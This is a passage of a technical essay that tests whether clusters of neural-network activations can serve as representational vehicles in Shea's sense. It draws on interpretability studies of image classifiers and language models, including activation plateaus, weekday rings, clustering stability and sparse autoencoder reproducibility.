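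The effects of changing activations are difficult to compare between layers. In a network where each layer receives only the output of the one before, replacing the whole vector at any layer with that of another picture makes the network give the other picture's answer, so every layer has the same, maximal effect. Researchers can instead change one component of the vector, but the effect then depends on the size of the change relative to the vector. Schulte and Rügamer found that vectors grew longer with depth in all three of their language models. For example, adding a component of length 5 would be a large change in an early layer where vectors have length 10, but a small one in a later layer where they have length 100. Causal tests are therefore better suited to comparing possible groupings within one layer than to choosing the layer.

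The third candidate is agreement across neighbouring layers, because a group found at only one layer may be an accident. Through most of ResNet152, adjacent layers shared about 95% of each picture's nearest neighbours. But when each layer adds its output to its input, such agreement is almost automatic. If two vectors are 50 units apart and the next layer adds a vector of length at most 1 to each, they will still be between 48 and 52 units apart, whatever the layer computes. Small changes also accumulate, and Doimo and colleagues found that half of the neighbours had changed after 20 to 30 layers.

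Using agreement between layers as a test would also count against the layers where new distinctions appear. Just after layer 142 of ResNet152, as the first classes emerged, the overlap dropped to 55% in a single step. In the language models, the neighbours at the dimension peak predicted the neighbours in fewer of the following layers. But the neighbours at the peak were similar across models, so the peak layers come closest to meeting Shea's requirement that other networks can share a vehicle.

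None of these rules selects a single layer for every purpose, but a researcher can combine them to test a specific claim. They would first state the property and the token position, then find the layers where a probe can detect the property, and check that changing the corresponding component alters the relevant answers. They could then treat consecutive layers with the same groups as one stretch and confirm it on new inputs. In ResNet152, layers 97 to 142 are a candidate stretch for the distinction between animals and artefacts. Doimo and colleagues did not test whether the later layers use that distinction, so causal evidence is still missing.

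## Whether nearby activations are treated alike

Even within a single layer, clustering assumes that the distance between activation vectors affects how the rest of the network processes them. Shea's argument for clusters depends on this assumption, since he holds that later layers process nearby vectors similarly. A continuous network does process two vectors similarly if they are close enough together. Only testing can show whether the members of an actual cluster are close enough, and tests on image classifiers and language models have given different results.

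### How far later layers can stretch a difference

Let F be the function that the remaining layers compute, from an activation vector to the network's output scores. F has a Lipschitz constant L if, for every pair of vectors h and h′,

‖F(h) − F(h′)‖ ≤ L ‖h − h′‖

The outputs must then converge as the vectors do. For a single ReLU layer, L is at most the largest factor by which the weight table stretches any vector, because ReLU never increases a difference. For n layers in a row, the factors multiply:

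L ≤ L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

With many layers, this bound can be too loose to help. If each of ten layers can double a distance, the bound is 1,024. Suppose a classifier's top score at h is 5 points above the next. The gap between two scores can change by at most √2 L ‖h − h′‖, so the bound guarantees the same answer only within a distance of 5 / (√2 × 1,024) ≈ 0.0035 of h. In the Gaussian example with 4,096 units, typical vectors were 90.5 apart, so the guarantee would cover no other vector in the sample.

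The product can also greatly overstate how much the network stretches distances. For example, one layer might double the first coordinate and halve the second, and the next layer might do the reverse. Each layer can double a distance, so the bound for the pair is 4, but together they leave every vector with positive entries unchanged. Ten such pairs have a bound of about a million but still preserve all distances between these vectors. A network with a large bound may therefore treat nearby activations similarly or very differently.

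### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer, although a person would still classify it as before. Wide layers make such changes easy to find. Suppose a unit has 4,096 incoming weights, each 1 or −1, and receives independent standard Gaussian activations. Its weighted sum then has a standard deviation of 64. Moving every activation by 0.05, up where the weight is 1 and down where it is −1, shifts the activation vector a distance of only 3.2 but raises the sum by 0.05 × 4,096 ≈ 205, more than three standard deviations. A random change of the same length typically alters the sum by about 3.

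*Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019) observed a similar contrast inside a trained image classifier. It compared adversarial changes to ten pictures with random changes of equal size, and followed both from layer to layer. In the network's first two stages, most of the differences grew, and the adversarial ones grew faster. An altered picture can therefore begin in the same cluster as the original and later move to another. A researcher who tested the first cluster only with random noise might miss this.

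Shea could reply that his claim concerns inputs the network handles correctly, and that ordinary inputs rarely contain such carefully chosen changes. This is a reasonable defence of clusters as a description of normal operation. But it depends partly on which vectors ordinary inputs produce, so closeness alone does not ensure similar treatment.

### Excessive invariance

Networks can also treat inputs alike when they differ in ways that matter. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call this excessive invariance in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They built an image classifier that can run backwards, from its last layer to a picture. For ImageNet, the classifier uses only 1,000 of the numbers in that layer, one score per class, to produce its answer. They combined the scores from one picture with the unused numbers from another, then ran the network backwards.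 The resulting picture looked like the second but received exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 classes.

The classifier was about as accurate as ResNet18, a standard network, so poor training did not cause the failure. ResNet152, an ordinary classifier that cannot run backwards, also gave some pictures about the same scores as pictures with quite different content.

In the last layer of the reversible network, two vectors can have identical scores but be far apart because they differ in the ignored numbers. K-means on the whole layer could put them in different clusters, although the network makes the same decision for both. Shea accepts that distant points can receive the same treatment, so this doesn't refute his premise, but it shows that clusters can divide what the network treats as one type.

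Forcing a network to treat nearby inputs alike does not necessarily improve its groups. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist small changes were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to another kind of attack, which changes the correct answer without changing the network's answer. A short stroke can turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, so a good network must sometimes separate inputs that are close together.

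### Plateaus in language models

Language models provide better evidence for Shea's premise. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts and recorded the last token's vector after the first layer, A for one prompt and B for the other. They then replaced A with mixtures of the two,

A + α(B − A)

and measured how the final layer changed as α rose from 0 to 1. One pair of prompts described a house and differed only in whether the last word was "very" or "in". The final layer changed little at first, jumped near the middle, and then changed little again. The flat stretches are called activation plateaus or stable regions.

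Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump became sharper in larger models and with more training. In untrained models, the change was almost even. Hundreds or thousands of units could switch on or off along a path that seemed to cross only one border between plateaus, so the plateaus are much larger than polytopes. Several families of models showed similar results, but Gemma did not.

Small changes around these vectors therefore make little difference, as Shea's premise requires. But the edges of a plateau depend on the network's response, and there may be no gap between the activations where the response jumps. If the jump is at α = 0.5, the network treats the mixtures at 0.45 and 0.55 differently but those at 0 and 0.4 alike, although the second pair is four times as far apart.

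For similar prompts, such as two that ended in "mist" and "dust", the final layer changed at a steady rate. Janiak and colleagues take this to mean that both vectors lie in the same region. The evidence for this is weaker because they divided each change by the pair's total change, so the curve does not show whether that total was small.

Plateaus seem to build up over many layers. In *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found that each additional layer of GPT-2 Large made the plateaus flatter and the jumps between them sharper. When they held constant the outputs of the feed-forward steps, which process each token separately, the plateaus disappeared. Holding the attention outputs constant had little effect.

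The size of a plateau also depends on the direction. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) turned activation vectors by equal angles towards different directions. Sensitivity, measured by the effect on the model's output probabilities, varied by a factor of up to about 70. Replacing an activation vector with either of two others at the same Euclidean distance from it can therefore change the output by very different amounts.

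One could try to correct for this by giving sensitive directions more weight in the distance. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim modelled the effect of a change v as a function of

w₁|f₁ · v|ᵖ + w₂|f₂ · v|ᵖ + …

where each f is a direction and each w is its sensitivity. If p = 2, a reweighted Euclidean distance would capture the effect exactly. For directions that they derived from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", p was about 2.3, while for random directions it was about 2. With two equally sensitive directions at right angles, a p of 2.3 means that an even mixture of the two must be about 5% longer than a step along either one to have the same effect. Reweighting would thus remove most of the error for such a pair, though the right weights may differ elsewhere in activation space.

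Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial vectors from the directions of a sparse autoencoder and did not find plateaus around them like those around real activations. A cluster mean is also an artificial vector, and there may be no input that produces it. Shea's modest version, which takes the centres of clusters as the basic vehicles, therefore needs evidence that the network treats a centre the same way as the members around it.

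### Rescaling a layer

Even if the network treats nearby vectors similarly, rescaling a ReLU unit can change the distances between a layer's vectors without changing the network's outputs. Suppose a layer of two ReLU units produces the vectors (0, 0), (0, 2), (3, 0) and (3, 2) for four inputs. Doubling the second unit's incoming weights and constant, and halving its outgoing weights, changes the vectors to (0, 0), (0, 4), (3, 0) and (3, 4). The network still computes the same function, but k-means with two clusters groups the inputs differently.

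| Split | J before | J after |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 4 | 16 |
| Top and bottom | 9 | 9 |

The best split changes from left and right to top and bottom. If the first unit responds to dogs and the second to beaches, k-means groups activations by their response to dogs in one network and to beaches in the other, even though both networks give the same output for every input.

This is a problem for clusters and for views that place content in distance relations. On-off patterns don't change, because multiplying a total by a positive number doesn't change its sign. Azhar's regions also keep the same members, because the borders move with the points.

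Training can favour some scales over others, but not because of what the units represent. For example, weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, discourages tiny incoming weights paired with huge outgoing ones. Standardising each unit removes the arbitrary scale, but in this example it turns both versions into the same square. The two splits then tie at J = 4, so clustering no longer favours either one.

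In transformers, whether vectors can be rescaled exactly depends on where they come from. The hidden units of feed-forward steps that use ReLU can be, because ReLU(2z) = 2 ReLU(z). Rescaling is not exact with GELU, since GELU(2) is 1.95 while 2 × GELU(1) is 1.68. Llama's feed-forward steps multiply two sets of totals, only one of which passes through an activation function, so the other set can be rescaled exactly. The vectors that attention copies between tokens can also be rescaled exactly, because they pass through two weight tables in a row with no activation function in between.

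Most researchers cluster the residual stream, where the problem is smaller. The layers read the stream through a normalisation step that depends on the vector's length, so stretching one axis generally changes the model's output, even if the weights are adjusted to compensate. Rotating the whole stream leaves the output unchanged if the weights that read from it and write to it are adjusted to match, though some kinds of normalisation allow only certain rotations. Rotation preserves Euclidean distances and angles, so the clusters stay the same.

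Standardising the units can make distances depend on a rotation that makes no difference to the model. Suppose two independent units have variances of 100 and 1. Standardising gives them equal weight. If the activations are first rotated by 45 degrees, however, both units have a variance of 50.5, so standardising doesn't change their relative scale, and the points still vary ten times as far in one direction as in the other.

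### Rings

Some activation vectors lie on curves, where distances can be informative even without separate groups. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found rings for the days of the week and months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They trained sparse autoencoders, grouped the learned directions by cosine similarity, and rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time. For some groups, the rebuilt vectors formed a circle in calendar order.

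They then tested whether models use the rings to answer questions such as which day is two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. Moving the vector for the starting day to another day's position on the circle in an early layer changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. GPT-2 also has a ring but answered only 8 correctly, so having a ring does not show that a model can use it for this task.

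K-means has to cut a ring into arcs. For example, 12 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 can represent the months. With k = 4, grouping December with January and February, March with April and May, and so on gives J = 2.05. Starting the groups one or two months later gives the same J. January and December share a group in two of these three solutions but not in the third. On a continuous ring, rotating the borders between groups by any angle doesn't change J, so there are infinitely many best solutions.

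Engels and colleagues interpreted one result as a sign that the weekday ring is continuous and also represents times between the days. Although the vectors mostly sat at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing in between, adding "very early" or "very late" to a day moved its vector towards the previous or the next day.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, dispute this reading. They fitted a smooth curve through the average vectors for the seven days and moved activations along it in equal steps. In an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B, steps between days had a large effect on later layers, while steps near a day had little. These areas of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from each day, like the spokes of a wheel.

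The spaces between days on the ring also seemed to represent nothing. Clock times shifted a day's vector by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts. Moving a vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure time by less than 0.02 hours, whereas a step of the same size in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours. When a prompt left it unclear which of two days was meant, the vector moved from one day's position straight towards the centre of the ring instead of around it.

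These results support clusters for weekdays, but the clusters may not show up in ordinary distances. In excerpts from web pages, vectors for the same day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 times the radius apart. Much of the spread came from the surrounding text, which shifted all seven days together. When Gupta and colleagues put each of the seven days into the same excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven vectors, the spread fell to 0.23 and seven clear clusters appeared. This method requires the researcher to decide beforehand which words to vary.

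The evidence for seven separate states has limits too. Part of the sensitivity pattern came from changes in the scores for the weekday names themselves, though a weaker pattern remained without them. Weekdays are also a discrete set, so the result may not apply to quantities that vary continuously.

### The counting curve

The number of characters in a line of text is much closer to a continuous quantity. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, breaks lines in text of a fixed width. The model must track how many characters have appeared since the last line break. The average vectors for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95% of their variance. Replacing the average vector for one count with that for another within those six dimensions was enough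 to change where the model broke lines.

The researchers also found ten learned directions for the count, each active over a different range. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Because the ranges overlap, the strengths of two neighbouring directions indicate where a count lies between them. K-means with k = 10 would instead give each count a single label. It could put 47 and 48 in different clusters and 40 and 47 in the same one, even though the model's representations of 47 and 48 are almost the same.

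Distance is also a poor guide to larger differences in the count. As two counts move apart, the cosine similarity of their vectors becomes negative and then positive again, so the vector for one count can be closer to the vector for a distant count than to the vector for a count in between. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to fitting a strongly curved line into few dimensions. Nearby counts still have similar vectors, so Shea's premise can hold locally even where clusters are the wrong description.

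### Measuring distance by the effect on outputs

One remedy for several of these problems is to measure how far apart two vectors are by what they do to the network's output. If p and q are the output probabilities that follow from two activation vectors, the Hellinger distance between them is

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

where √p is the list of square roots of the probabilities in p. The distance is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs that share no possible answer. For example, (0.9, 0.1) is 0.10 from (0.8, 0.2) and 0.63 from (0.1, 0.9).

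Mathematicians say that such a distance is "pulled back" from the outputs to activation space. For a small step v from an activation vector h, it is approximately

‖J v‖ / √2

where J is a table of how fast the square root of each output probability changes with each activation at h. Doubling a ReLU unit's output and halving its outgoing weights halves the matching column of J, so the two changes cancel. Shea's processing topography analysis uses a similar idea, but measures the effect on the next layer.

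*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) used Hellinger distance to test whether curves in activation space match curves in a model's outputs. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B simple questions about days, months, letters and ages. They fitted one curve through the average activation vectors for the different answers and another through the average outputs. The table shows how strongly two measures of distance in activation space correlated with distance along the output curve.

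| Answers | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Straight-line distance, which k-means uses, was the worse guide in every case. The very high correlations in the middle column are less impressive than they look. If the answers are spaced about evenly along both curves, distance along either curve mostly depends on how many answers lie in between, and the correlation will be high whatever the curves' shapes.

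Wurgaft and colleagues also moved activations along the curve and found that the model's answers changed smoothly from one value to the next. When they moved activations along a straight path, the probability often jumped between answers that were not neighbours. They made these changes at layer 28 of 32. Gupta and colleagues used the same weekday questions but moved the vectors at layer 2, and the outputs changed in steps. An output-based distance can therefore make the weekdays look like a smooth ring in a late layer and like seven groups in an early one.

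The direct version of this distance takes little extra compute, because the model produces the outputs anyway. Measuring along paths takes far more. A set of 1,000 vectors has 499,500 pairs, so testing 50 points between each pair would take about 25 million runs through the remaining layers.

More seriously, the direct version can erase intermediate steps. In a network where each layer receives only the output of the one before, the activation vector at any layer determines the final output. The output-based distance between two pictures is therefore the same at every layer, and so are the groups. In ResNet152, the early division between animals and artefacts would appear only to the extent that the final probabilities reflected it. Measuring the effect on a later hidden layer could preserve such steps, but that layer's units may also be open to rescaling.

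The researcher must also choose which outputs to compare. Wurgaft and colleagues used the probabilities of the possible answers and put all other tokens into a single category. Two vectors could then have a distance of zero if they lead to the same weekday but a different tone later in the text. In a language model, the effect of a vector also depends on the other tokens, so two vectors may be close in one prompt and far apart in another.

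Finally, if "near" means "has a similar effect on the output", the network treats nearby vectors alike by definition, so Shea's premise no longer provides evidence that clusters are vehicles. A defender of that claim would still have to find real gaps between the groups and show that new inputs fall into the groups for the right reasons.

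## Whether the same groups return

Stability is the degree to which the same groups return when a researcher collects new inputs or restarts the algorithm. A real gap between two groups of activation vectors should still be there after either change. Stability is easy to measure, and many researchers use it to choose the number of clusters. But groups can be stable without any gap between them, and an algorithm can give unstable results on data with obvious groups.

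### Measuring agreement between two groupings

The adjusted Rand index, which Doimo and colleagues used to compare density peaks with classes, compares two groupings pair by pair. Suppose that the first grouping puts A pairs of items together, the second puts B pairs together, and S pairs are together in both. With N pairs in total, the index is

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

where E = AB/N is the number of shared pairs to expect by chance from groups of these sizes, and M = (A + B)/2 is the value that S reaches if the groupings are identical.

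If six items are grouped first as {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} and then as {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}, the first grouping puts 6 of the 15 pairs together and the second puts 7. They share four pairs (1 with 2, and every pair among 4, 5 and 6). So E = 2.8, M = 6.5 and the index is 1.2/3.7 = 0.32, although only item 3 has moved. The score is low partly because there are so few items. With 600 items in two equal groups, moving one item to the other group gives 0.99, and moving 100 items, the same fraction as in the example, gives 0.44.

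The index also falls when one grouping only subdivides the other. For example, splitting {1, 2, 3} into {1, 2} and {3} gives 0.71. The index can also be negative. When rescaling a ReLU unit changed the best split of four inputs from left and right to top and bottom, no two inputs stayed together, and the index was −0.5.

In *Clustering Stability*, von Luxburg (2010) prefers the minimal matching distance for theoretical work. It pairs the groups in one grouping with those in the other so that as many items as possible agree, then gives the share of items that still disagree, which is 1/6 in the first example. This distance is easier to interpret than the adjusted Rand index but does not correct for chance.

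### What can change between runs

Changing several things at once makes it impossible to tell why the groups differ, so a researcher has to vary the possible causes separately.

To test how much the groups depend on the sample, researchers usually cluster random subsets of the inputs. The groups may not appear if the subsets are too small, but subsets that contain nearly the whole dataset will give similar results simply because they share most of their inputs. Two random subsets that each contain 80% of the dataset share about 64% of it, and researchers can compare the groupings on those shared inputs. With k-means, they can instead assign each missing input to the nearest mean and compare the groupings on the whole dataset.

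K-means can return different groups from the same data because its starting means are random. Von Luxburg (2009), in *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm*, argues that when groups are well separated, the result depends essentially on how many starting means fall in each group. If the algorithm picks K data points at random as starting means from K groups of equal size, the chance that each group receives exactly one is K!/Kᴷ, which is 50% for two groups, 9% for four and 0.04% for ten. If one group receives two means and another receives none, k-means often splits the first group and merges the second with a neighbour. Keeping the best of many runs helps, but with ten groups, 100 random starts have less than a 4% chance of including one with a mean in every group. Spreading out the starting means works better than repeating random starts.

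Changing the number of clusters, the algorithm or the preprocessing can also change the groups, but here some disagreement is expected. For example, a grouping into ten cannot be identical to a grouping into twenty. It is more useful to check whether each of the ten groups combines whole groups from the twenty or splits some of them.

Retraining the network is the most demanding test, and Shea's account needs it because he requires vehicles that other networks can share. The units of two networks do not correspond, but a researcher can give both the same inputs and compare the resulting groups with the adjusted Rand index. Laakso and Cottrell, and later Townsend, retrained small networks but compared distances instead of groups. Bäuerle and colleagues followed pictures of the indigo bunting, a blue bird, through three large image classifiers. Inception V3 had groups for plain backgrounds,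 then blue birds, then indigo buntings. They could not find the blue-bird group in ResNet50 V2 or ResNet50, and ResNet50 also lacked the group for plain backgrounds. These networks differ in design, so the comparison does not show how much the groups would change if someone retrained the same network.

### Why stable groups need not be real

The usual way to choose the number of clusters by stability is to perturb the data many times, cluster each version into k groups, and average the distances between the resulting clusterings. Researchers repeat this for each k and keep the one with the lowest average. The intuition is that if there are four real groups, k = 5 forces the algorithm to split one of them, and which one it splits will vary with the sample. With k = 2 it has to merge groups, and there may be several equally good ways to do so.

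*A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) showed that this intuition relies on symmetry. It considered algorithms that find the grouping with the lowest value of some objective, such as J for k-means. In a large sample, the average of J per point is close to its value for the whole distribution. So if one grouping is clearly the best for the distribution, nearly all large samples will give groupings close to it, and therefore close to each other. The algorithm is then stable, whether or not the best grouping follows any gaps.

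Their simplest example is a set of points spread evenly between 0 and 1. For every k, k-means has a single best solution, which cuts the line into k equal pieces, so it is stable even though the points form no groups. If a layer represented brightness along a line without gaps, k-means could return the same "dark", "medium" and "bright" clusters from every large sample.

In another example, the points fill two intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16. With k = 3, k-means must split one interval. If both contain the same number of points, the average of J per point is 0.83 whichever interval it splits, so the result varies with the sample. But if the left interval contains 49% of the points, splitting the right one gives an average of 0.82 and splitting the left one gives 0.84. In a large enough sample, k-means then splits the right interval every time, and three clusters look stable.

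Symmetry can also make the right number of clusters look unstable, as with two parallel lines of evenly spread points, each 4 units long and 2 units apart. For k = 2, the average of J per point is 1.33 whether each cluster is one of the lines or one cluster contains the left half of both lines and the other contains the right half. Small differences in sampling determine which solution is chosen, and the adjusted Rand index between the two is about 0. For k = 4, the best solution cuts each line in half and is stable. Choosing k by stability would therefore give four clusters instead of the correct two. Single linkage, which joins points through their neighbours, would find the two lines.

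*Stability of K-Means Clustering* later proved that, for distributions over a finite number of points, the stability of k-means depends only on how many best solutions there are. Like the earlier result, this concerns an ideal version of k-means that always finds a best solution. The real algorithm can get stuck on a worse one, which makes stability more useful for choosing k. Von Luxburg showed that if the data have well-separated groups and the starting means are suitably chosen, the most stable k is often the true number of groups, because extra means land in different groups from run to run. But this assumes the data have well-separated groups, which Shea needs to establish.

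### Comparing with data that have no groups

A better test compares how stable the clusters are in the real data and in similar data without groups. This comparison is necessary because, as von Luxburg points out, instability tends to rise with the number of clusters, k, even when the data contain no groups. A raw score for k = 20 is therefore hard to compare with one for k = 3.

A common baseline is made by shuffling each unit's values separately across the inputs, which keeps each unit's range but removes the relations between units. The researcher clusters many shuffled datasets, then either checks whether clusterings of the real data are significantly more stable or divides the instability for the real data by the average for the shuffled data. Von Luxburg writes that in her experience such corrections often made no difference, though she had not studied this systematically.

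Shuffling is a weak baseline for activation vectors because it removes the correlations that units usually have. Suppose two units have Gaussian activations with a correlation of 0.9. The points form one long cloud without gaps, and k-means with k = 2 cuts it across the middle every time. After shuffling, the cloud is round, so cuts in all directions are about equally good and the results vary. The real data look much more stable than the baseline, but only because the units are correlated. A stricter baseline draws new points from a single Gaussian cloud with the same averages and correlations. If k-means is just as stable on that cloud, its stability on the real data is not evidence of separate groups. Even this baseline may be too weak when activations lie on a curve, because k-means can be more stable on a curve without gaps than on a Gaussian cloud.

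Comparing the network with an untrained copy can show whether training produced the groups, since inputs such as handwritten digits may already form groups before any training. This comparison doesn't test whether there are gaps between the groups.

The researcher has to put any baseline through the same steps as the real data. Otherwise, a group that the preprocessing creates will be missing from the baseline and look like a discovery.

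### Internal symbols

Lee and Vijayan hypothesized that networks develop abstract codes of their own, so they called the clusters they found in image classifiers "symbols". They took 200 training pictures from each of 78 classes and kept those the network classified correctly. They used segmentation models, which outline objects, to locate the object in each picture. They then divided the object's area into a three-by-three grid and recorded one activation vector for each cell. With one object per picture, this would give up to 140,400 vectors per layer.

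They then removed vectors whose values were all below the layer's mean activation, because otherwise the most prominent cluster centre would be a vector of zeros. This is reasonable if weak vectors carry no information, but it can create gaps. Suppose a layer has two units, only one of which is active at a time, with activations spread evenly from 0 to 1. The points form two lines that meet at the origin. The mean activation is 0.25, so the rule removes the corner where the lines meet and leaves two pieces 0.35 apart.

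The remaining vectors went through UMAP, a method that reduces them to a few dimensions, three in this case. UMAP first links each vector to its nearest neighbours, here 50. A link to a neighbour at distance d has the strength

exp(−(d − ρ)/σ)

where ρ is the distance to the nearest neighbour. UMAP chooses σ separately for each vector so that its 50 strengths add up to log₂ 50, or about 5.6. It then arranges points in three dimensions, pulling strongly linked ones together and pushing others apart.

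This procedure distorts distances in two ways. First, if all the distances in one region become ten times larger, ρ and σ also grow tenfold and the strengths stay the same, so a loose scatter of vectors can look as dense on the map as a tight clump. Second, at most four points can be equally far from one another in three dimensions. Near the end of a classifier, the class means tend towards equal spacing, and 78 equally spaced means need 77 dimensions. The map must therefore place some classes closer together than others, even if their means are equally spaced in the network. UMAP also uses random numbers to arrange the points, so its maps can differ between runs.

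These distortions follow from how UMAP works, but their effect on the symbols is unknown because Lee and Vijayan did not compare their results with clusters of the original vectors. UMAP may also help, since distances in wide layers are very noisy and combining information from many neighbours may reveal groups that individual distances do not. But Bäuerle and colleagues avoided such maps, arguing that they discard a lot of information.

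The last step was X-means, a version of k-means that chooses the number of clusters itself. It tries splitting clusters in two and keeps a split if it raises the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = ln(likelihood) − (p/2) ln n

where p is the number of parameters and n the number of points. The first term rewards a close fit, and the second penalises extra clusters. X-means usually computes the likelihood as if every cluster were a round Gaussian cloud of the same width, so it may split a single elongated cloud. For example, take points spread evenly through a block that is twice as long as it is wide and deep. Splitting it in half adds about 0.35 per point to the first term and costs 2 ln n in the second. With 10 points the gain is 3.5 and the cost 4.6, so the block stays whole. With 100 points the gain is 35 and the cost 9.2, so X-means splits it, although there is no gap.

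Lee and Vijayan allowed at most 1,000 clusters. The table shows how many X-means found at four depths.

| Network | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 960 | 940 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| ResNet50 | 967 | 992 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| VGG19 | 837 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| DenseNet121 | 895 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

They infer that activation vectors become less alike with depth. But where the count is exactly 1,000, X-means stopped because it reached the limit, and it might otherwise have kept splitting. The table also cannot show whether the third and fourth depths differ.

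The researchers also repeated their class predictions for ResNet18 with fixed numbers of clusters, from 500 to 2,500. At the fourth depth, accuracy stayed between 78% and 82%. They conclude that the exact number matters little and note that many symbols are redundant and could be merged. However, the stable accuracy gives no reason to prefer any of these numbers as the number of representation types. It also doesn't require gaps between clusters, because cutting a continuous cloud of vectors into 1,000 small pieces gives good predictions if neighbouring vectors tend to belong to the same class.

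### Neural activation patterns

Bäuerle and colleagues avoided several of these steps. They clustered the vectors with HDBSCAN without first reducing their dimensions, and kept its default minimum of five pictures per group.

HDBSCAN usually keeps the branches that persist over the widest range of densities, but they kept the leaves, which are the smallest branches at the ends of the tree. This gave them smaller and more uniform groups that were easier to interpret. But leaves can also be chance clumps, because even random points will include some places where five or more lie close together. With the minimum group size fixed at five, doubling the number of random points should roughly double the number of such clumps.

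In tests by Bäuerle and colleagues, the number of groups generally grew with the number of pictures. They describe the additional groups as more fine-grained, and some may well be. Without a count from data that have no groups, one cannot tell how many are due to chance. The number also depended on how they summarised each unit's grid of values. For example, when they used only the mean, the pictures with artificial white backgrounds fell into three groups.

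Bäuerle and colleagues also compared groups from the training and test pictures of CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs. Red trucks formed a group in both sets, but a group of night pictures appeared only in the training set. They acknowledge that different subsets of data can produce different groups, and consider this acceptable for a tool that helps people explore a network. This variation is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to treat the groups as representation types.

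Eight machine-learning practitioners mostly agreed on names for a selection of the groups. This shows that those groups make sense to people, but not that the same groups would return in another sample.

HDBSCAN leaves some pictures out as noise, which makes stability harder to measure. When two runs each leave out half the pictures, a researcher can treat the noise as one large group, but this counts unrelated pictures as belonging together. The researcher can instead compare only the pictures that both runs placed in a group, but the index then doesn't show how many were left out. Reporting the share left out alongside the index solves this second problem.

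### Sparse autoencoders on the same test

If unstable groups count against clustering, a similar test should apply to the directions that sparse autoencoders learn. Since one vector can contain several directions, researchers compare the directions themselves instead of using the adjusted Rand index.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same activations of Pythia 160M, a small language model, in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They paired the 32,768 directions of each autoencoder one to one to make the average similarity as high as possible, once using the encoders' weights and once using the decoders'. A direction counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% were shared. The share was 30% for autoencoders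 with about 131,000 directions trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model. When the researchers trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of an autoencoder's directions appeared in none of the other eight.

Two directions that match at a cosine of 0.7 can differ by 46 degrees, but such a match is very unlikely to be an accident. In a space with 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically within 0.04 of zero.

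Earlier studies reported more consistent results across seeds. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to which of two seeds was used, even though the seed also changed the data. Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference from their own results to the type of autoencoder and the number of directions. The older studies used smaller autoencoders with ReLU and a penalty on the strengths. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK autoencoders, which keep the k largest strengths for each vector and set the rest to zero. They found more overlap with the older type, and also with fewer directions, a smaller k and longer training.

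The number of directions in an autoencoder also affects which ones it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 directions on one layer of GPT-2. Of the 1,536 directions in the second smallest, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such directions to the smaller autoencoder tended to reduce its errors, so it had missed some information.

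Larger autoencoders can also combine directions that smaller ones keep apart. Suppose a vector is the sum of a "blue" direction and a "square" direction, each of length 1 and at right angles. Using both directions to describe the vector requires a total strength of 2, while a single "blue square" direction requires only √2, or about 1.41. A penalty on total strength therefore favours the combination. With three colours and three shapes, an autoencoder needs six directions to keep the properties separate and nine to combine them. Given enough directions, it may learn the combinations, much as k-means needs a separate cluster for dogs on beaches.

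To look for combinations in GPT-2, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a first one. It rebuilt a direction for Albert Einstein from directions for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. When they gave a language model descriptions of a direction's parts, it picked the right direction out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. But the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the first one's directions, so these descriptions leave out a lot.

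In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often each direction returned across 96 seeds. They used GPT-2 and TopK autoencoders with 16,384 directions, and required only the decoder's directions to match. On average, a direction returned in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of directions returned in at least 95% of the other runs, and 9.8% returned in at most 5%.

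| Study | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|
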